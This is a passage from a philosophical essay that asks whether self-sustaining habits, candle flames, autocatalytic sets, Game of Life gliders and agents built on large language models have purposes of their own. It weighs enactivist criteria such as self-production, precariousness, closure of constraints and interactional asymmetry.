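Di Paolo's other example, addiction, makes it harder to trace all norms back to survival. Each cigarette relieves a craving that earlier ones helped create, and helps create the next craving. The habit sustains itself while it damages the lungs. If metabolism were the only source of norms, we could only describe the smoker's behavior as a malfunction. Di Paolo can say that the habit and metabolism set conflicting standards, so that going without a cigarette fails the first and meets the second. This fits the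 experience of many smokers, who want both to smoke and to stop.

But the norm in addiction is not clearly independent of metabolism. Nicotine changes the brain's chemistry, and withdrawal is partly a bodily disturbance that a cigarette temporarily corrects. Compulsive gambling would be a better example because the gambler takes no drug, though it too depends on a brain that evolved to pursue rewards.

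### A habit that nobody designed

In "Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior" (2014), Matthew Egbert and Xabier Barandiaran showed how a habit could sustain itself. Their simulated robot starts with no task. As it moves, its controller records what the sensors register, what the motors are doing and how both are changing. When the robot later comes into a similar situation, the closest records push it to repeat what it did before and pull it back toward the path it usually takes.

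Records fade unless the robot keeps returning to them. In simplified form, the strength *s* of a record changes at the rate

*ds/dt* = −*a* + *bc*,

where *a* is the rate of fading, *b* is the rate of reinforcement, and *c* measures how close the robot's present situation is to the recorded one, from 0 (far away) to 1 (the same). The record survives in the long run only if the average of *c* is at least *a/b*. If *b* is ten times *a*, for example, a robot that is either exactly in the recorded situation or far from it must spend a tenth of its time there.

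Suppose the robot moves toward a lamp until the light is strong, backs away until it is weak, and then approaches again. Each round refreshes the records that produce the next one. If someone removes the lamp, the sensors no longer register the recorded sequence, and the records fade. The habit therefore depends on the controller, the robot's body and the lamp together. Egbert and Barandiaran found that such habits could form under certain conditions and that different environments produced different ones.

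This answers one objection to Di Paolo's robots from 2000, which is that he fixed the bounds in advance and rewarded the robots for reaching lights. Nobody chooses which habit will form in Egbert and Barandiaran's robot, and what threatens a habit depends on the habit. Dimming the lamp might end one and leave another untouched. An observer can work out the conditions in which each habit would persist without knowing what Egbert and Barandiaran wanted from the robot.

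They did, however, choose the rule by which records fade. If they had set *a* to zero, old records would never have disappeared, and a habit could have survived any interruption. A violinist's skill fades because her brain and muscles change when she stops practising, whereas the robot's habit fades because a line of code subtracts a little from every record. Whether anything inside a simulation can really be precarious is a separate dispute.

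The habit also does not meet Di Paolo's own requirement of adaptivity, because the pull toward the usual path depends on where the robot is, not on whether the habit is weakening. A habit that is about to disappear therefore gets no extra help. Like the cell that lives off its reserves, the habit withstands small disturbances but does not regulate itself.

Di Paolo, Thomas Buhrmann and Barandiaran developed a more demanding version in their book *Sensorimotor Life* (2017). They think a single habit is too small to be an agent, so they look at networks of "sensorimotor schemes", organized ways of sensing and moving such as reaching, grasping or pouring. Schemes depend on one another. Someone who can no longer grasp a cup will also stop pouring tea, and the skill of pouring may then decline for lack of use. A person who loses the use of one hand can rebuild the network by learning to hold the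 cup differently. *Sensorimotor Life* proposes that such an agent acts to preserve its whole organization of skills, and that this gives its actions standards that metabolism alone does not supply.

Their proposal makes the earlier claim that values need not concern bodily survival somewhat more specific. It can explain why a pianist with an injured finger works out new fingerings even though she could live comfortably without playing. It less clearly explains why she would rather play Schubert than scales, since scales might preserve more of her technique.

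Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, apply the idea to particular goals. They explain how an organism can make a mistake by referring to its present organization instead of natural selection among its ancestors. They treat a goal as a temporary attractor, a condition toward which activity tends for a while, and connect it through means and ends to the maintenance of the whole network. Picking up a kettle serves making tea, which is part of a morning routine, which helps keep a whole way of life going. A marble in a bowl also has an attractor, at the bottom, so an attractor must also be connected to something that maintains itself to count as a goal.

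### Does a habit need a living body?

In *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, Di Paolo (2010) asks whether habits may be autonomous identities beyond the organism, and draws implications for robotics. If they are, enactivists cannot deny that a machine has purposes merely because it has no metabolism. A machine could have purposes if its activity formed a pattern that sustained itself and could fail.

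Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, accepts this possibility. She starts from three conditions for agency that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed in 2009:

1. An agent marks itself off as an individual.
2. It is the source of its own activity and does not merely undergo what its surroundings do to it.
3. It regulates that activity according to norms of its own.

The third condition excludes the tremors of someone with Parkinson's disease, which come from inside the body but serve none of the person's norms. None of the three conditions includes being alive. Tomczyk argues that some systems can meet all three without being alive as a whole. Her examples are a person closely coupled with a device, such as an aid that replaces one sense with another, and a group of people who create and enforce their own rules. She concludes that biological life is not necessary for autonomous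 agency and that an artificial agent may one day exist.

Her examples give this conclusion little support, because both contain living people. She acknowledges that these people are directly responsible for the system having norms and being active at all. For the group, Tomczyk cites the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that a social system consists of communications that produce further communications, so its members are not among its parts. But as the management theorist John Mingers objected, Luhmann did not explain how communications arise from the people who communicate. A committee with no members left would produce no further communications. The examples show that an agent can have nonliving parts or be something other than an organism, but not that it can exist without any living things.

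Tomczyk also lets observers draw an agent's boundaries quite freely. Barandiaran and colleagues say that a newborn kitten is not the agent of its movement when its mother carries it closer to keep it warm. Fred Cummins replied that an observer could treat the cat family as one system, which would then be moving a part of itself. If real self-maintaining systems overlap, this freedom is harmless, because the observer only chooses which one to study. But if the choice helps determine which systems exist, their purposes also depend partly on an observer, which is the view that Varela gave up.

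A better argument for the same conclusion starts from human purposes. A hunger striker puts her body at risk for a political cause, and a novelist may neglect his health to finish a book. Their standards of success do not follow from what keeps their cells alive. To explain such purposes by self-maintenance, enactivists need to appeal to patterns above the level of metabolism that have their own norms. But if they describe these patterns in terms of mutual dependence and the risk of falling apart, the description does not require living parts. They would then need a further reason to exclude a robot whose habits fit the description equally well.

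Jonas's account of metabolism suggests that the stakes of a habit come from the body that has it. A violinist needs a metabolism to play, but can give up playing and live for another forty years. When a habit disappears and no living creature is worse off, it is hard to see that anything bad has happened. If a man stops cracking his knuckles, we don't pity the habit, but we may pity a pianist who can no longer play, because she has lost something. On this view, a habit's standards can differ from those of metabolism, but they matter only because they are the standards of a living being. A robot's habit would depend on certain conditions to continue, but nobody would lose anything if it ended.

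The violinist needs a metabolism, but this does not settle the question, because one thing can depend on another without getting its purpose from it. An animal, for example, depends on oxygen but does not get its purposes from it. The knuckle-cracking example is more persuasive, because it suggests that a pattern can maintain itself and be at risk without having any interest in continuing. The cycle of itching and scratching in some skin diseases is a similar case, since scratching irritates the skin and causes more itching. Defenders of *Sensorimotor Life* can exclude both cases by requiring a whole network that regulates itself, but they would then have to explain why more complexity and regulation make persistence matter.

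Enactivists who use these examples against habits also weaken their case for the cell. If a self-sustaining pattern can end without anything being bad for it, then a cell's self-production and precariousness do not show that its death is bad for it. Jonas would answer that nothing of the cell remains alive when it stops metabolizing, whereas the man survives the loss of his habit. But this compares the cell with the man rather than with the habit, which ends as completely as the cell does.

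Enactivists could still insist that only producing a material body creates stakes, and treat habits as ways such a body lives. This would exclude Egbert and Barandiaran's robot, but enactivists would then have to explain what producing matter contributes that other kinds of self-maintenance lack. If they cannot, they should accept that a nonliving machine could have purposes through its habits, and that some of those purposes might be as trivial as driving back and forth in front of a lamp.

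## The candle flame and the Game of Life glider

Many things much simpler than a habit keep themselves going. The heat of a candle flame melts the wax, vaporizes it and ignites the vapor, which produces more heat. The hot gas rises, carrying off waste and drawing in fresh oxygen. If the flame gets too cool to ignite the vapor, it goes out. *The Whole Person. Towards a Naturalism of Minds and Persons*, an account of the psychologist Mark Bickhard's work, uses the flame as an example of a process that maintains itself.

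A flame fits Jonas's description of an organism, since it exists only as long as it is active and exchanges matter with its surroundings. Yet hardly anyone thinks it wants to keep burning or that a draft is bad for it. This is a serious problem for Weber and Varela, who held that whatever produces itself has purposes. Froese and Ziemke can reply that they gave only necessary conditions, but then they have not explained why a bacterium has purposes and a flame does not.

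The flame is an example of what the chemist Ilya Prigogine called a "dissipative structure", which is anything that a flow of energy or matter maintains. Whirlpools and hurricanes are others. *Motility at the origin of life* (2013) reviews an argument by Nathaniel Virgo that very simple dissipative structures, of the kind that form where chemicals react and spread, share many properties with organisms.

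*Pregnant Agencies* gives the enactivist reply that all such systems tend to decay, but only living ones actively counteract it, by balancing self-production against keeping themselves distinct. A cell would starve if it sealed itself off completely and dissolve if it let everything through. "Actively" does little to distinguish living systems from flames, because a flame also counteracts its own extinction by melting more wax. The need for balance distinguishes them better, since a flame has no barrier that it must keep partly open.

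### Molecules that make one another

In an autocatalytic set, molecule A speeds up the production of B, B speeds up the production of C, and C speeds up the production of A. No molecule makes itself, but together they make more of all three. In *On the naturalisation of teleology*, García-Valdecasas (2021) argues that such a set has every feature of autopoiesis except a physical boundary, and that it plainly has no purposes.

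Maturana and Varela had denied that these sets are autopoietic because the reactions do not make the container that determines where they take place. García-Valdecasas finds this somewhat arbitrary. Varela said that a system is living because of its process of self-production, not the materials that go into it, and García-Valdecasas suggests that a membrane may be just one of those materials.

But if a purpose has to belong to something, a boundary that the system makes for itself helps to settle what the purpose belongs to. When a chemist pours two flasks of the same autocatalytic set into one, there is no longer any fact about which molecules belonged to which set, whereas two bacteria in the same flask remain separate organisms.

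García-Valdecasas also argues that nothing benefits from autocatalysis, because the new A molecules are different molecules from the old ones and "the set" is only an abstraction. But a cell also replaces its molecules with others of the same kind. If replacement rules out a beneficiary in the flask, it should also rule one out in the cell, unless the cell is a whole in some way that the set is not.

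His last argument is that self-organizing systems destroy the conditions they depend on. He relies on the principle of maximum entropy production, which holds that such systems organize themselves to use up available energy as fast as they can. Physicists dispute how widely this principle holds, but the flame does burn its own wax. Bacteria in a closed flask also eat all their sugar and then starve, so using up supplies does not distinguish flames from organisms. Some bacteria can slow down when food is scarce, which might distinguish them from flames.

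### Constraints that depend on one another

The main attempt to exclude these cases comes from Maël Montévil, Matteo Mossio and Alvaro Moreno. Mossio, Bich and Moreno (2013) hold that organisms differ from other natural systems because they realize a closure of constraints. Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, spell out what this means. They distinguish processes, in which matter and energy change, from the constraints that shape those processes. A thing *C* is a constraint on a process *P* over a period *τ* if two things are true:

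1. *P* goes differently when *C* is there than when it is not.
2. Over the period *τ*, *P* leaves unchanged the features of *C* that make this difference.

A riverbank is a constraint on the water because it directs the flow and looks the same an hour later. An enzyme is a constraint on the reaction it speeds up because the reaction leaves it unchanged. The sugar in that reaction is not a constraint, because the reaction consumes it.

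Over longer periods, constraints wear out. One constraint depends on another if the other constrains a slower process that makes or repairs it. A set of constraints is closed if each depends on at least one other in the set and at least one other in the set depends on it. The system remains open, since it takes in food and energy.

A cell has this structure, which we can follow through three of its many constraints:

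1. An enzyme helps to make molecules for the membrane. Each reaction is over quickly and leaves the enzyme intact, but the membrane would gradually fail without new molecules.
2. The membrane keeps the cell's contents together. Among them are the ingredients of ribosomes, the structures that build proteins, so the cell could not assemble new ribosomes without it.
3. Ribosomes build new copies of the enzyme, which would otherwise run out as the old copies decay.

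The membrane therefore depends on the enzyme, the ribosomes on the membrane, and the enzyme on the ribosomes.

The flame also maintains a constraint. Wax vapor and oxygen rush through the hot zone, which keeps roughly the same shape and determines where they burn. This is the only constraint the flame maintains, and the burning renews it directly. The wick is another constraint, because it draws up the melted wax, but the flame slowly destroys it without replacing it. Moreno and Mossio conclude that a flame determines itself only minimally, whereas in an organism each constraint survives by helping to maintain the others. *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs* (2024) says more cautiously that candles, tornadoes and the water cycle have closed loops of processes, but not necessarily of constraints.

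The caution is justified, because a well-made candle seems to have a small closure of constraints under a literal reading of the definition. Michael Faraday pointed out in his lectures on the candle, around 1860, that the air rising past a good candle cools its outer edge, which stays solid and forms a cup that holds the melted wax. Over a few seconds, the cup constrains the wax, and the pattern of the air current constrains the cooling. The current keeps the cup from melting, and the cup keeps the flame supplied with the fuel that drives the current.

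Defenders could say that the candle has two such constraints and a cell has thousands. Moreno and Mossio allow degrees of self-determination, and García-Valdecasas notes that Mossio and Leonardo Bich reluctantly considered whether dissipative structures might be a nonbiological case of self-determination. But if the difference is one of degree, enactivists have to either accept that flames have a little purpose or say how much closure a purpose requires.

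The autocatalytic set is a greater difficulty. *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition* (2024) states that every collectively autocatalytic set achieves closure of constraints. This follows from the definition, because each catalyst emerges unchanged from the reaction it speeds up, and another catalyst in the set governs its production. So closure of constraints more or less excludes the flame but admits the three molecules in the flask. To exclude them, its defenders would have to require the system to produce the flask, which is also a constraint, and they would then be relying on the boundary after all.

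### For whose sake?

Mossio and Bich (2017) hold that closure makes an organism inherently teleological because its activity helps to maintain the conditions for its own existence. García-Valdecasas objects that this explains why the organism persists but not who benefits. He points out that a heart is necessary for heart attacks as well as for circulation, but heart attacks are not its function. Mossio and Bich can exclude this example because heart attacks do nothing to keep the heart going. The general objection is still sound, because closure can show which system would benefit from its own continuation, if anything would, but not that continuing is a benefit.

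García-Valdecasas prefers the theory of the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, who imagined a capsule he called an autogen. It contains an autocatalytic set, and one of the set's by-products assembles into a shell. Shells form fastest where the reactions are fastest, so they tend to enclose the catalysts. The closed shell stops the reactions before they use up all the raw material. If something breaks the shell open where there is more material, the reactions start again and form a new shell, or several.

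The capsule improves on the flame because each of its processes keeps the other from running out of control. García-Valdecasas argues that this makes the whole capsule a beneficiary. But a chemist can describe how the shell stops the reactions without saying that this benefits anything, and can describe the cell in the same way. The capsule also fits poorly with Jonas's argument, because it does nothing while closed and still exists, like a torpedo in a warehouse.

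### A ring with a permanent catalyst

The dispute about boundaries and closure is easier to settle in a system whose rules we know completely. In 1974, Varela, Maturana and Uribe built one such system, a particle model in which a ring of links forms around a catalyst and replaces its own decayed parts.

The catalyst is an exception to the self-production the model was supposed to show, because none of the model's reactions makes it. It also never decays. If the ring falls apart permanently, the catalyst remains intact and may gather another ring around itself. In this respect the ring produces itself less completely than an autocatalytic set does, although it has the boundary the set lacks.

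The repair also relied on a rule in the original program that the published description left out. Barry McMullin and Varela found this rule when they rebuilt the program in 1997. It stopped loose links near the ring from bonding with one another. Without it, the links inside tended to clump together, and few were free to fill a gap.

The model nevertheless started a field. *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016) surveys its successors, which range from toy physics to fairly realistic chemistry. They are far more abstract than biologists' usual models of cells, but they explain how the boundary forms and persists, which the usual models normally assume.

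### The glider

The cognitive scientist Randall Beer found an even simpler example in the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. The game takes place on a grid of squares that are either on or off, and every square has eight neighbors. *Biological arrow of time* (2024) gives the rules. A square that is on stays on if two or three of its neighbors are on, and otherwise goes off. A square that is off comes on if exactly three of its neighbors are on.

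A glider is a pattern of five squares:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| off | on | off |
| off | off | on |
| on | on | on |

At the next step, the top square and the one at the bottom left go off because each has only one neighbor that is on. Two new squares come on, one at the left of the middle row and one just below the pattern. At every step, two squares go off, two come on and three stay on. After four steps the original shape is back, one square down and one to the right. No square stays on for more than four steps in a row, so the glider soon consists of entirely different squares.

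Beer treats each of these changes as a process, comparable to a chemical reaction. One process enables another if the square it leaves on or off is among the neighbors that determine what happens next. He also counts the surrounding layer of off squares as part of the glider, since it separates the five on squares from anything else on the grid. According to *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life* (2020), Beer finds that the glider meets both conditions for autopoiesis, because its processes regenerate the network that produces them and the pattern makes its own boundary.

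He finds the same for the block, a square of four "on" squares that never changes. Each of the four has three neighbors that are on, so each keeps the others on. A contributor to The Observer, an electronic newsletter on autopoiesis, had argued in 1993 that the block does not qualify because it has no metabolism and is "more like a rock". But the block can repair itself if someone switches off one of its squares, because that square has exactly three neighbors that are on and so comes back on at the next step. The glider is more fragile. Switching off the top square in the pattern above turns it, within three steps, into a ring of six squares that never moves.

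Few people would say that a block has purposes. So unless Beer has applied the definition too loosely, we have the same reason to doubt that self-production is already self-affirmation as we had with the 1974 ring.

### Where a glider ends

*The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* uses Beer's method to determine exactly which of the disturbances that can touch a glider destroy it and which do not. A glider can travel in four directions and has four phases, which gives 16 forms. After a harmless disturbance it may continue in a different form, for example heading in another direction. In *Biological Organisation and Viability*, a thesis that Beer supervised, Gaul (2025) sorts these disturbances into six classes and extends the method to automata with larger neighborhoods.

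This gives the glider a viability set that nobody chose. The rules of the Game of Life don't refer to gliders, so they include no condition for when one has ended. McShaffrey, Agmon and Beer (2026), in *Matters of life and death in computational cell biology*, call limits like the glider's intrinsic, because they follow from the processes that keep the individual together, and call limits extrinsic if the modeler imposes them. Most computer models of cells have extrinsic limits. The programmer decides, for instance, that a cell dies when its energy falls below some level. The bounds on the neurons of Di Paolo's robot were also extrinsic.

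Nobody can yet work out the intrinsic limits of a real cell. McShaffrey and colleagues report that cells can recover after the outer membranes of their mitochondria, which supply much of their energy, become porous, as long as enough mitochondria survive. Biologists once thought that this damage always killed the cell. Enactivists base a cell's norms on such limits, but anyone can calculate them exactly only for patterns such as gliders, which do not seem to have norms.

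### Three kinds of fragility

Enactivists can answer that they never meant self-production to be enough, because a system must also be precarious. Di Paolo and Thompson formalized this in 2014, and *Reformalizing the notion of autonomy as closure through category theory* (2023) restates their version. Every process in the system must enable, and be enabled by, at least one other, and the whole system must cease to exist if these enabling relations fail. The glider appears to satisfy both requirements.

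Beer and Di Paolo use the glider to illustrate systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility, which differ in what a system's definition hardwires and what emerges and needs upkeep. It helps to apply this test to the ordinary game:

- The glider as a whole is emergent, since the rules refer only to single squares. It can therefore break up, which is a systemic fragility.
- The particular processes that make up the glider are also emergent. A square comes on only if other processes have left exactly three of its neighbors on, so the processes can fail along with the whole.
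- The squares themselves and the rule that updates them are hardwired. They never wear out, and keeping a square on uses no energy. The ordinary game has no energy at all, so any thermodynamic fragility must come from an analogy or from an addition to the rules.

A bacterium is fragile in all these respects. Its enzymes lose their shape, its membrane leaks, and it has to use energy to rebuild them.

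The glider also doesn't need to take anything in. On an empty grid it travels forever, and only a collision can end it, whereas a bacterium in pure water dies even if nothing hits it. Jonas made this need for outside supplies central to his account of organisms, but the formal definition of precariousness leaves it out.

### Can a pattern in a computer be at risk?

Some theorists conclude that autonomy requires real matter and energy. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) describes the view of Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo and colleagues, who held in 2004 that an autonomous system must keep itself far from thermodynamic equilibrium, using an active boundary and an apparatus for converting energy. The glider has no such apparatus. It depends on the computer's power supply, which it does nothing to maintain.

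Beer's reply is implicit in his claim that gliders are autopoietic "with respect to the GoL physics", the rules of the game. A glider does not maintain the hardware it runs on, just as a bacterium does not maintain the protons in its atoms or the laws that govern them. Every self-maintaining system depends on something it does not maintain, so the glider's reliance on hardware does not by itself show that the glider is not at risk.

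Pausing the program stops everything on the grid at once, including whatever might threaten the glider, so it resembles stopping time more than stopping a metabolism. This weakens the objection that the glider can exist at rest like the torpedo because a user can pause the program for a year and then resume it. Saved copies are a better objection, since a user can restore a glider after it breaks up. Still, if a laboratory could rebuild a dead bacterium molecule by molecule, we would hardly conclude that starvation had never threatened it.

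The word "simulation" also covers quite different cases. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) points out that "death" in many simulated environments is an arbitrary state chosen by the experimenter, after which the program begins another episode. A character that dies this way has lost nothing it was maintaining. When a glider ends, however, its pattern actually disintegrates. The glider also isn't a model of something else, the way a simulated storm is a model of a real storm.

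Recent models add more of what the glider lacks. *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance* studies neural cellular automata, in which a small neural network updates each square. Their patterns persist through constant small changes, and recovered less well from damage when the researchers suppressed these changes. The researchers call this an empirical analogue of precariousness. But people normally train such networks to grow a shape they have chosen, so although the pattern maintains itself by its own activity, its target comes from outside.

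*Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search* comes closer to what Froese and Ziemke asked of engineers. The researchers design an environment with its own simple physics. Without having to specify a body in advance, they then search for patterns that form one, hold together and respond to what they meet.

If someone gave such a pattern parts that decay, a need for supplies and the ability to regulate itself, only the requirement that it be made of real matter would still exclude it. Di Paolo's definition of adaptivity does not include that requirement. It refers to states, a boundary and rates of change, all of which a program can have. Those who insist on matter can say that a decay rate in a program is only a number, whereas an enzyme decays whether or not anyone represents it. This is true of a model of an enzyme, but less clearly true of a pattern that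 exists only on the grid, because the program's rule causes that pattern's decay rather than representing it. The requirement for matter therefore needs a separate argument, since it does not follow from precariousness as enactivists have defined it.

### Which conditions exclude the flame

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, also think that self-maintenance is too broad a criterion. They observe that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all return to a stable state, but that the norms governing them have different origins. They credit enactivists with explaining why agency is more than manipulating symbols, but complain that enactivists do not always specify what internal organization a system needs in order to anticipate events and act selectively.

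Their own theory separates four conditions that others conflate. A system is autonomous if it regenerates its own constraints, and goal-directed if it maintains itself in a way biased toward staying viable. It has agency if it also anticipates possible futures and this changes how it deals with its surroundings, and it is open-ended if it can remake its own norms. The theory also includes time, since constraints act, decay and get replaced at different speeds. This fills a gap, because a diagram of which parts produce which does not show whether replacements arrive before the old parts fail. But the theory defines goal-directedness by what a system tends to maintain, so it does not explain why maintaining it is good for the system.

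The cases in this section differ on four more basic points:

| System | Parts or constraints produce one another | Makes its own boundary | Needs supplies | Changes what it does when in danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candle flame | Barely | No | Yes | No |
| Autocatalytic set in a flask | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ring in the 1974 model | Links but not catalyst | Yes | Yes | No |
| Glider | Yes | Yes | No | No |
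| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the last column excludes all four nonliving systems, and even there the flame comes closer to qualifying than it appears to. If melted wax floods the wick, the flame shrinks, but the shrinking can lead to its own reversal. A smaller flame melts less wax, so it can use up the pool, expose more of the wick and grow back.

Read strictly, Di Paolo's definition excludes the flame. An adaptive system must respond differently depending on whether things are getting worse or better, and a flame of a given size melts wax at about the same rate whether it is shrinking or growing. But Egbert and colleagues' simulated cells fail this test for the same reason. A bacterium that starts to digest another sugar because glucose is low, rather than because it is falling, might fail too.

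Bickhard's distinction between simple and recursive self-maintenance, which *Life as Plasmas* also uses, handles these cases better. A flame sustains itself by always doing the same thing, faster or slower. A bacterium can switch to a different kind of activity when conditions change, for instance from running to tumbling, or from one set of enzymes to another. Requiring this ability excludes the flame, the autocatalytic set, the ring and the glider, but not the bacterium.

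Requiring regulation does not exclude Grey Walter's tortoise, however, once we add the device that destroys its circuit when the battery runs flat. The tortoise then keeps itself in existence by switching from avoiding the bright lamp to approaching it. But it makes none of its own parts, including the shell that forms its boundary. Enactivists therefore need regulation to exclude the flame and self-production to exclude the tortoise. Di Paolo had an independent reason for requiring regulation, since a system without it cannot do better or worse while it survives. Enactivists have yet to give a comparable reason why a system must make its own parts before anything can matter to it.

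## Large language models and the agents built on them

A large language model is a network trained to continue text. Like Grey Walter's tortoise, it makes none of its own parts, so enactivists who require self-production can exclude it just as quickly. But it can state a goal in words, draw up a plan and carry it out, which the tortoise could not. Barandiaran and Almendros give the fullest enactivist account of such systems in *Transforming Agency* (2024). They conclude that a large language model is not an agent, meaning a system that acts for goals of its own, but they also think that critics who call it a "stochastic parrot" underestimate it.

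Enactivists' verdict on large language models starts from how the models work. A program splits the user's prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network turns the tokens into numbers, passes these through a series of blocks (96 in GPT-3, a model from 2020) and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one token at random, weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. In training, an algorithm compares the network's probabilities with the token that came next in the training text, and slightly adjusts every parameter to reduce the error. Later training rewards answers that people or other models rate highly. The parameters then stay fixed. To build an agent, engineers put the model inside a program that runs it repeatedly, stores notes for it and connects it to tools such as a web browser.

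### Three conditions for agency

They apply a test from *Defining Agency* (2009) by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, whose three conditions Tomczyk later used. An agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings as an individual (individuality), act by its own norms (normativity) and be the source of what it does (interactional asymmetry).

Interactional asymmetry is the hardest of these to define. An agent need not supply the energy, since a gliding bird uses the wind. It need not dominate the course of events either. Gravity controls a diver's descent as much as it controls the fall of someone who slips off the same cliff. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore look at who changes the terms of the interaction. Let *S* be the state of the system, *E* the state of its environment and *Q* the conditions that govern how they affect each other:

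*dS/dt* = *F*<sub>Q</sub>(*S*, *E*)

*dE/dt* = *G*<sub>Q</sub>(*S*, *E*)

So far the two sides are on a par. The asymmetry comes from a third equation, in which the system changes some of the conditions, *p*, during a limited time *T*:

Δ*p* = *H*<sub>T</sub>(*S*)

The diver uses her muscles to push off the rock, and from then on the conditions of free fall apply. The environment does not usually change the conditions in this systematic way.

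The last row of the table gives the verdict of Barandiaran and Almendros on ChatGPT, and the other rows come from the 2009 paper.

| Case | Individuality | Interactional asymmetry | Normativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis that benefits it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kitten whose mother warms it | Yes | No | Yes |
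| Bacterium whose metabolism guides its swimming | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT | No | Partly | No |

Life is sufficient for agency on this account but not necessary, so ChatGPT does not fail merely because it isn't alive.

### Why a transformer fails

ChatGPT runs on a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Barandiaran and Almendros find it hard to say which part of the system would be the individual. It could be the text in process, the network that transforms the text, or the hardware, which runs the same way whatever it is processing and can also sit idle. People build and maintain all of this. The model does not produce itself through its activity, and its activity does not even affect it directly, since its parameters are the same after a million conversations as before.

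A large language model fails the normativity condition because nothing it does keeps it from falling apart. Its goals come from the error measure and rewards that engineers chose for its training. Barandiaran and Almendros see its failure to detect its own mistakes as a symptom of this. A chatbot could often find an error in its answer when the user asked it to check, but would otherwise carry on or repeat itself.

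A language model's training goals come from outside it, but that can't settle whether it has purposes of its own, because natural selection also shaped the receptors of *E. coli* from outside. Enactivists attribute norms to the bacterium because its metabolism can fail, regardless of how its receptors arose. A chatbot has nothing comparable, since a wrong answer does it no damage.

Barandiaran and Almendros judge language models less severely on interactional asymmetry. They describe the basic model as reactive, because a prompt starts it and it keeps no internal state between prompts. They suggest asking a chatbot to think of a number and keep it secret. The number isn't stored anywhere unless it appears in the text. But each token the model produces becomes part of its next input, so the model partly shapes its own later output, and the programs that turn models into agents extend this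 ability.

### Purposes at second and third remove

Enactivists still have to explain why a system without purposes produces such purposeful text. When someone asks a model how to bake a cake, it lists the steps in an order that leads to a cake. Barandiaran and Almendros call such output purpose-structured. The people who wrote the recipes in the training data wanted their readers to end up with a cake, and this purpose shaped the texts the model learned from. The output is also purpose-bound, because later training keeps it within limits that people recognize as appropriate. Without that training, a model might add an advertisement for ovens after the recipe, as many web pages do.

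They connect this with the distinction that John Searle and other philosophers draw between intrinsic and derived intentionality. Intentionality is the property of being about or directed at something. A thought has it intrinsically, whereas a sign has it only because of what people think. A printed recipe, for example, gets its aim from the cook who wrote it. A language model gets its aims from texts, which got theirs from people. If the model then writes a plan and follows it, the plan's aims are one step further removed from people.

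This account does not fully fit the argument that Jonas began and Froese and Ziemke extended, which holds that a goal is either the system's own or comes from a designer, user or observer. Someone who published a recipe in 1950 did not assign a purpose to a language model, and the model's designers may not know which aims it has acquired from its training data. If it pursues an aim that neither they nor the user wanted, nobody assigned that aim. Barandiaran and Almendros can say that the aim is still derived, since it depends on what people once wrote, but then a purpose can be derived without anyone having assigned it.

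A goal can also be derived from someone else and still be the system's own. Children get most of their ambitions from other people, often through language, and eventually make them their own. Enactivists can explain this by saying that the child is a self-maintaining being who takes the ambition into a life that matters to her. This explanation relies on self-maintenance, and the number of steps between the goal and its original source adds little to it.

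### What newer agents change

Much of what Barandiaran and Almendros say about memory, reactivity, mistakes and performance describes systems from 2023 to 2025. As of late 2026, agents built on language models keep notes from one session to the next, can start work without a new request, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Barandiaran and Almendros compare the basic model's memory to that of Leonard Shelby, the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. Newer agents have much better notes, but these are usually stored outside the network. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) still lists persistent online learning and a stable internal state among the things current models lack. Yet Leonard's case also shows that memory is not the main issue, because his goal of finding his wife's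 killer is his own even though he has to read it from his tattoos.

Memory has some bearing on individuality. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent on a long job may replace older text with a summary. Whatever the summary leaves out is lost unless the program keeps the original. A plan then survives only if the agent keeps copying it into each new summary, which it does partly because the plan guides its work. This resembles a habit that fades without practice, and may be the closest that ordinary agents come to sustaining something by their own activity. But the copying sustains only the plan. Although the plan depends on the model, the model would run just as well on a different text.

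The ability to start work unprompted affects whether an agent meets the condition of interactional asymmetry. An agent can schedule itself to run again the next morning, install new software or give instructions to other agents. In the equations, it changes *p*, the conditions under which it will deal with its surroundings, much as the diver does when she pushes off. Somebody wrote the instruction that first started the agent, but this does not seem to count against it, since no animal brings about its own birth either. Barandiaran and Almendros reply that such extensions do not make a model an agent as long as it lacks individuality and norms of its own. That may be so, but their objection then rests on those other two conditions. If we grant for the sake of argument that a newer agent is an individual, it seems to meet the condition of interactional asymmetry.

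Newer agents also find many of their own mistakes. A coding agent runs the program it has written, reads the error message and tries again. This removes one piece of evidence that such agents lack norms, but it does not change whether they meet the enactivist condition for having them. The evidence was always weak, because enactivists attribute norms to a bacterium that swims toward a useless chemical relative of galactose without noticing its mistake, and deny them to a thermostat, which corrects every departure from its setting.

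Barandiaran and Almendros's remarks about weak performance are now the most outdated. They imagine an agent that is 98% accurate and still puts a mixture of eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge, because its errors accumulate. If each step succeeds independently 98% of the time, and the agent cannot repair a mistake, it will get through 50 steps without an error only about 36% of the time (0.98<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.36). An agent that checks its work and corrects its mistakes can do better. Barandiaran and Almendros considered it too early to judge whether language models could operate even "as if" they were genuine agents. The models now can, at least on software tasks. This has no bearing on whether they meet the three conditions, which Barandiaran and Almendros say concern something more fundamental than performance.

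Progress has therefore weakened their case on interactional asymmetry and removed some of their evidence about norms. The rest of their case depends on self-maintenance. The agent still does not make or repair its own components, and its parameters would still exist if it never ran again.

### Stakes in conversation and the small world of algorithms

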